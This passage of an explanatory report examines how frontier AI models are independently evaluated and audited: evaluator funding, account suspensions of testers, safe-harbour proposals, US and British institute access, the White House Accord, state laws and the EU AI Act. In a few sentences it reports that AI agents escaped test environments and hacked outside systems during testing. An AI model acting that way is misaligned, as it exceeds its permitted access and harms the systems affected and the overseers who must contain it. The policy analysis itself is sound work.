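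A standard like this is useful even when an agreement falls short of it. If one evaluator reports that the company approved the evaluator's staff and withheld results on internal models, and another reports neither restriction, readers can give the second report more weight. Without a common list, the second evaluator may have had the same restrictions and forgotten to mention them. But minimum conditions don't determine how close an embedded evaluator's access should be to an employee's, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say embedded evaluation still has no standards.

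GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends more demanding terms, with continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a concern. Transluce's six-week pilot and Apollo's four-month pilot both have end dates, so neither would count as continuous. A company may train several internal models in a year, and an evaluator who leaves in January can't vouch for claims about the capabilities of a model that appears in March.

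Funding is harder to standardise. When Anthropic announced the deal with Accenture, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying the evaluator itself, but neither system exists yet. In a pooled system, companies would pay into a common fund, and someone other than the company under test would choose and pay the evaluator.

If five companies each paid $40 million a year into such a fund, an evaluator that published a damaging report on one of them would have no fee from that company to lose. If the company left the fund in response, the fund would still have 80% of its money. An evaluator that gets all its income from one company could be forced to close if it lost that customer.

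A fund doesn't remove every incentive to be lenient. All five companies might prefer cheap and gentle tests, and could get them if they appointed the fund's managers. The managers would therefore need some independence from the companies. A voluntary fund would last only as long as the companies were willing to support it, but a legal duty to contribute would keep them in even when the results were bad.

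### Testing without an agreement

Most published independent scores come from people who simply opened an account. They don't need a company's approval to publish, and the company doesn't choose their questions. But they accept its terms of service, which commonly forbid users to reverse-engineer the model, get round its safeguards or use its answers to train a competitor. An ordinary test of science or programming questions breaks none of these rules. Tests of hacking or dangerous biology come much closer to breaking them, and an automated system may not distinguish a researcher from an attacker.

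A provider that suspects misuse can suspend a tester's account. In January 2024, Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen described in IEEE Spectrum how Midjourney, which runs an image generator, had banned Southen while he was investigating how closely its pictures resembled film stills. Testers of hosted language models depend on their accounts in the same way.

A suspension can also distort the results already collected. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, grouped by subject, and the account stops working after 120. If the cybersecurity tasks came last, the score leaves them out and doesn't represent the whole test. If the tester had put the tasks in random order, the 120 would still be a fair sample, unless the suspension depended on which tasks had already run. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error would rise only from 2.8 percentage points with 200 tasks to 3.7 with 120. Testers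 should shuffle the tasks, save each answer as it arrives, and report the suspension. For sensitive subjects, it is better to ask the provider for permission before testing.

Researcher access programmes fall between these two approaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give approved researchers free API credits, and OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000. That would pay for replicating a short multiple-choice test, but not for a run like ProofCouncil's on ten mathematics problems. The credits don't necessarily come with a different model, more information or protection from suspension. The company decides who gets them, so a researcher who expects to apply again has some of the same reasons to be tactful as a paid evaluator.

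In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a stronger protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under the technical safe harbour, it would protect their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting independent reviewers decide who qualifies and by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

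Companies worry that attackers would call themselves researchers. The proposal addresses this partly through the rules on conduct, under which anyone who publishes private data or keeps a serious flaw secret would lose the protection. Companies could also still act against real harm, but they would no longer be the only ones to decide whether a critic's test was legitimate.

Computer security researchers already have some protection of this kind. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account, and it isn't clear that measuring a model's ability at chemistry would count as security research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws to companies, introduced a safe harbour for AI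 research. It protects researchers only where a company has adopted it.

For most capability tests, the technical part of the proposal matters more than the legal part. A company is unlikely to sue someone for publishing a model's low mathematics score, but it can close the tester's account immediately, and a tester without a contract has no committee to appeal to.

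## Who does the testing and what the law requires

Nearly all the testers described so far need permission from the company whose model they test. The company can turn down a request, let a contract lapse or close an account, and most testers have no right to object. The main exception is the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand access to general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini.

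| Kind of tester | What it mostly measures | How it gets access | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public trackers, such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis | Scores that allow comparison between companies | Paid API, sometimes with early access | No |
| Non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research | Long tasks, dangerous abilities, deception | Negotiation with each company | No |
| Commercial assessors, such as Accenture's Faculty | Whether models and safeguards work as the client intends | Contract with the client | No |
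| Universities | Particular skills, and the quality of other people's tests | Paid API, research credits, open weights | No |
| Government institutes in Britain and the US | Abilities that bear on security, such as hacking | Voluntary agreements | No |
| European Commission | Compliance with the EU's AI Act | Legal request | Yes |

Testers with the least access are often the freest to publish. A commercial assessor may read confidential records, but the client who pays for the report may keep it private. University researchers can spend a year checking whether a test measures what it is supposed to, but by then companies have often replaced the models in the study.

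In September 2026 companies and officials in Washington were arguing about which of these bodies to trust. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the leading companies. One alternative is a contractor such as Booz Allen, which tests AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance, not how often a model writes insecure code or how much its answers vary. Booz Allen would gain if officials turned to commercial assessors, but Syphard is right that many evaluations leave out variation in a model's answers.

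### How government institutes get their models

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. Leading companies have let it test models before release, but only voluntarily (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The government funds the institute, so it doesn't risk losing a fee if it publishes poor results for a company's model.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. Late that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports on both.

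CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model with open weights. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, and found that the best American model did better on almost every test. The US commerce secretary used the result to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Even if a government institute takes no money from AI companies, its government may want one side to win.

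Institutes don't publish everything they find, because details of an attack could help attackers and a test question is no longer secret once published. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators openly state a test's purpose and methods but withhold such details, according to UK AISI. This is a sensible rule for writing a report, but it doesn't determine which reports are published. If an institute tests ten models and publishes results for four, readers can't tell whether the other six results were dull or alarming.

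A larger worry is capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a legal testing requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. But it also suggests that, because there are only about five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. The workload looks manageable. If five companies each released a major model every two months, and each model were tested for the four weeks that the EU's code of practice recommends, testing would take 600 team-days a year. Three teams could do that, although they would need help with models that stay inside the companies.

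Both institutes belong to the international network that published the testing guidance described earlier. Its members founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and they share methods and divide up open questions. For example, Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems instead of models alone, and France's has written about what to test first when money and access are limited. French evaluators advise starting with the decision a result is meant to inform and asking which results would change that decision. Membership doesn't entitle one member to test another country's models, as Britain found in September 2026.

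### Washington asks to go first

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. An official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

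Anthropic seems to have complied. It had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, and its announcement described the model as available only to some US organisations. It had reason to take a request seriously because, according to Stan, the US government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the September releases as the institute's second setback in a month.

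Losing early access to Opus 5.5 did less damage than losing access to Mythos 5.1. Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, the institute could test it through an ordinary account, although with the public safeguards switched on. It had no such option with Mythos 5.1, so the institute, which had found both strengths and weaknesses in Mythos Preview, could not check Anthropic's claims about the newer model.

There is a reasonable case for letting US agencies test first, because a model that is good at breaking into computers could do a lot of harm if it leaked before anyone had repaired American systems. The public would lose little if those agencies published what they found. But the US government's main set of tests for hacking ability is classified, while the British institute has a record of publishing.

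On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says that the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and applies to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies may again share their models with the institute, but they don't have to.

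### Publishing, being audited and giving access

Laws on AI testing can impose three different duties. Suppose a company announces that its new model can't plan a serious cyberattack. A duty to publish would require the company to explain how it reached that conclusion. A duty to be audited would require it to let someone else check the explanation against its records. A duty to give access would let an outsider run the test again.

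| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Duty to publish | Duty to be audited | Duty to give access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | In force since June 2026 | None | None | None, but companies can volunteer |
| White House Accord (US) | Signed in September 2026 | None | A promise, with no penalty | None |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Yes | None | None |
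| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes | None | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes | Every year from 2028 | Only through the audit |
| AI Act (EU) | Commission's powers began in August 2026 | In part | None | Yes, if the Commission asks |

These measures deal mainly with safety and security, not ordinary capability claims, so they matter here when a company's safety case depends on what its model can or can't do.

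### The executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, focuses on hacking. It directs US security agencies to build a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST only has a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence or approval. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that officials reviewed the finished framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August.

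A company could therefore truthfully announce that the government had tested its model, even though the public had not seen the questions or the score. Readers would learn that the company had cooperated, but not what the model can do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies, and they already have secure buildings and staff. They would be well placed to find technical errors in the tests, but because they depend on the defence department, they would be less able to resist an agency that wanted a particular answer. Their findings might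 also stay classified.

### The White House Accord

The accord came in September, after a series of incidents in which models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
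2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Its auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require a public report.

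*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditor's job also seems to have changed. In the September text, the auditor assesses whether controls work, which could mean examining the company's procedures once a year. But The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's December statement, which refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". That sounds like continuous work on the models themselves. Two companies could therefore meet the deadline with very different contracts.

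Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then declare that they work. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it business, but the gap is real. Desai also suggests that reports state what the assessor left out, which would help readers no matter who does the assessment.

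The government has been firmer about incidents. In October its AI task force told companies they must report and fix security incidents involving their models. But the statement named no penalty for companies that don't comply, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

### State laws and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That rule would not cover an inflated mathematics score, but general advertising and investment laws might.

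New York's RAISE Act will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; California allows 15 days. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company this large. Bad publicity may deter these companies more than the fine does.

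Illinois adopted similar rules in July 2026. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Until then, a company can satisfy all three states without any outsider checking what it publishes. More broadly, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs that lawmakers are beginning to agree on published safety frameworks, which are the easiest of these duties for companies to accept.

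In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have gone further, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but argued that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws.

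On 23 July the two representatives introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. That version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised the bill.

The publication Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compares the revised act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ most on access:

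- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A company that wanted approval would probably have to let the regulator examine the model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

Dario Amodei compared Anthropic's evaluators to bank supervisors. Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, because a company couldn't send its evaluators away. None of the three is law, and even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

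### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access through the API or by other technical means, including the source code. It can use this power when a company's documents aren't enough to show whether the company is complying, or to investigate systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models), for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

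*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. Refusing an evaluation can itself lead to a fine, so providers have a strong reason to cooperate.

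The voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them. The Commission can still evaluate a company that signs, and can check whether it has kept the specific promises in the code.

The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research, according to The Next Web (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission's powers will be weakest over unreleased models, about which outsiders already have the least evidence.

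### What an AI audit would involve

The accord and the Illinois law both call for auditors, but the profession barely exists. Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 how it could work. Auditors would get deep and secure access to non-public information, use it to verify a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it.

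Auditors need to check a model's capabilities when a safety claim depends on them. If a company leaves out a safeguard because its model supposedly can't help design a weapon, the auditor has to find out whether the model can. The auditor has less reason to check the model's score on school mathematics.

The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence a reader can have in the conclusion. These differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe what testers receive.

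| Level | What the auditor can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about the company as a whole, from more non-public information and with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
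| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions that the auditor has to take on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's later assessment of Anthropic is hard to place on this scale because it went well beyond testing one system but covered only a single question, not the whole company.

### The comparison with financial audit

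Investors rely on an auditor to read a company's invoices in confidence and publish an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to work similarly, and point out that companies already show secret information to financial auditors, possible buyers and product-testing laboratories. This is a good answer to companies that claim secrecy makes outside scrutiny impossible.

The comparison with financial auditing is weaker on evidence. A financial auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can ask its bank, but an AI auditor who wants to know how many models a company has trained may have only the company's own logs, and a dishonest company could leave a model out. Without independent records of computing use, or something like them, auditors will struggle to rule out deception.

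Timing is another difference. Annual accounts describe a year that has ended, and the figures don't change afterwards, while an AI company may replace its models several times between audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also propose combining occasional deep assessments with automatic monitoring and with reviews after major releases or incidents. The yearly audit in Illinois could still work well for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, but it may come too late for a claim about a particular model.

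### Weak methods and friendly auditors

Critics can fairly ask what auditors would be certifying when the tests are so unreliable. Suppose companies make 100 claims, 10 of them false, and an audit approves every true claim but catches only half the false ones. It would approve 95 claims, including five false ones. Only about 5% of approved claims would be false, compared with 10% before the audit, but customers still couldn't treat approval as a guarantee.

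This is a reason to word audit reports modestly more than a reason to oppose audits. Even without a perfect test of what a model can do, an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it described, on the model it named, and reported all the results. The danger is that people will mistake an audit of paperwork for an audit of the model. Desai describes an attempt to combine the two, in which the American accountants' association and the start-up AIUC pair a standard examination of a firm's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

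The other objection is that companies will find auditors who give them favourable reports. Suppose each of five auditors independently has a 20% chance of approving a weak claim. A company that must commit to one auditor has a 20% chance of approval, while a company that can try all five and publish only a favourable report has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act want a competitive market of independent verifiers. Competition may produce better tests, but it may also reward lenient verifiers if companies choose and pay them.

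Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for lenient auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke bad auditors' accreditation. Several contributors to the proposal work for possible auditors, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, but no obvious interest in stricter supervision of auditors.

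Good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

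The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Measuring a chimney's smoke again is also easier than repeating a long test of a model that may have changed. Still, the factories' old arrangement looks a lot like the accord's, under which each AI company hires its own auditor.
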